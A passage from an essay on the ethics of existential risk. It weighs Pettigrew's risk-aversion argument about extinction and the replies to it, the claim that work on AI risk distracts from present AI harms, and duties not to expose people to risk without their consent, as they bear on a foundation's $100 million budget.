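The comparison of surviving with flourishing assumes that F is above zero. If the future would contain more misery than happiness, preventing extinction would make things worse. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of one worth −50. The expected value is 4, less than half the 9 it would be if the bad future were worth 0. If the chance of the bad future were 20 per cent, the expected value would be −2.

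Handfield argues in *A good exit* that, given enough time, impartial reasons to prolong the species are likely to turn into reasons to end it. The strongest reasons to go on would come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. A funder would then have good reasons to protect people alive today but much weaker reasons to secure a billion years of descendants. The case for saving the 760,000 lives in the running example doesn't depend on whether Handfield is right, as long as most of those people want to go on living.

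#### Risk aversion

A small chance of a terrible future matters much more to people who dislike risk. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that a moderately cautious person who accepts the usual longtermist values should favour extinction.

The argument uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability. A birdwatcher can visit one reserve and certainly see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher average, at 50, but it seems reasonable to choose the first. In Buchak's theory, a person shrinks the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Pettigrew's moderately cautious person raises that probability to the power of 1.5, so an even chance counts as about 35 per cent, and seeing 35 species for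 certain is about as good as the gamble.

Pettigrew then imagines a billion years in which ten billion people at a time live either very happily or in terrible misery. The happy future has a chance of one in 100,000 and the miserable one a chance of one in ten million. Extinction this century has a chance of one in 100, and a middling future has nearly all the remaining probability. A charity that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 makes all the other futures slightly more likely, in proportion to their existing chances. Its expected value is about a billion years of very happy life.

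The cautious person reduces the weight of the happy future to about three in 100 million and gives the miserable one a weight of about 15 in 100 million. Misery therefore counts almost five times as much as happiness, although it is 100 times less likely, and preventing extinction looks harmful. Pessimism about survival strengthens this result. If the odds of survival were 9.5 per cent and the probabilities of the other futures fell in proportion, misery would count about 15 times as much.

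Pettigrew extends the argument to people who don't mind risk themselves. In one example, the leader of a group of roped hikers must decide whether to climb a dangerous slope and can't ask the others, some of whom would rather go down. Going down seems right. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022) describes Buchak's related view that we should be highly cautious by default when our choices mostly affect future people. Pettigrew takes no position on what to conclude, and expects many readers to reject the values that lead to such a result.

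Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) attack each part of the argument in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in the philosophy journal *The Monist*. They see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk unless we act as their representatives. Adopting those attitudes as a rule also has strange implications when our choices determine who will exist. Suppose a couple's child will have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life wherever they settle, but would grow up to like risk if raised in the city and dislike it if raised in the suburbs. Under this rule, the couple should move to the city even if life there is slightly worse, because the gamble looks better to a child who likes risk.

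Their most practical objection is that hastening extinction is a poor way to prevent misery, and that it would be better to work directly against causes of misery such as permanent dictatorship. Almost nobody would agree to extinction, so anyone trying to bring it about would need something like war or disease, which could leave survivors in the kind of future the cautious person fears.

These are good reasons not to hasten extinction, but they don't show that a cautious person should pay to prevent it. Someone who accepts Pettigrew's values and numbers might reasonably spend the $100 million on making bad futures less likely. The numbers are open to doubt, though, because the result depends on the chance of a future as bad as the best one is good. With Pettigrew's other numbers unchanged, preventing extinction looks harmful only if that chance is above roughly one in 24 million, and nobody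 knows whether it is.

### Distraction from present harms

Critics of work on AI risk often say that it distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. The second is that if it does these things, it distracts from today's harms.

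Swoboda and colleagues find the evidence for the first premise weak. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking more about existential risk, but the success of ChatGPT could easily have caused both. Extra investment might also pay for work on present harms. Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and members of civil society have signed the same warnings.

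The argument is more convincing about money than about attention. If the foundation gives its $100 million to work on A, about 20,000 people will die whom medicines would have saved. The earlier calculation includes these deaths, and whether they are worth accepting depends on how much the work reduces A. Effects on attention are harder to count, since a legislator who worries about catastrophic AI may become more willing to regulate AI in general, or may neglect everything else. Some measures help with both existential risks and more ordinary problems. Better disease detection, for example, helps against both engineered and ordinary epidemics.

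Low survival odds alone are not enough to rebut the critics. If nothing would reduce A, even a terrible danger would not justify neglecting people the foundation could help today.

### Duties to other people

Some reasons to act don't depend on adding up outcomes. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest that the leader of the roped hikers should go down because of a duty not to expose other people to significant risks of harm without their consent. They claim only that this duty explains the case better than Pettigrew's rule does, not that it exists. But the duty is a familiar part of ordinary morality. It would apply to a company building a dangerous AI system or a laboratory making a virus more infectious, because hardly any of the eight billion people who would bear the risk have agreed to it.

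Pessimism weakens this duty much less than it weakens the expected value of work on B. A patient who has a 90 per cent chance of dying of cancer has as strong a right as anyone else not to be poisoned, and a laboratory that adds to B can't excuse itself by saying A will probably kill everyone first. The duty is less clear for a company that believes a more careless rival would take its place. Some philosophers think such a company is permitted to impose a smaller risk to prevent a larger one, and others think each company remains responsible for the danger it creates.

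A duty not to endanger people also can't settle most questions about a budget. Driving is permissible even though it puts strangers at some risk, so the duty must allow risks that are small enough or that bring enough benefit to the people exposed to them. The foundation also isn't causing A or B. The duty would forbid it to pay for research that made either more likely, but wouldn't determine whether it should spend the $100 million on prevention or on medicines.

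Governments have a more specific duty to protect their own citizens, which gives them a reason to act on A even if other countries do nothing. Forethought likewise accepts that special obligations to people alive now generally favour survival over improving the distant future. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the stakes for future generations are so great that any plausible moral theory should give them priority, even one that doesn't tell us to maximise good outcomes. Like their asteroid estimate, this argument is weaker if the danger returns every century, because there may then be only a few future generations to protect. Duties to people alive now would then become a much larger part of the case.
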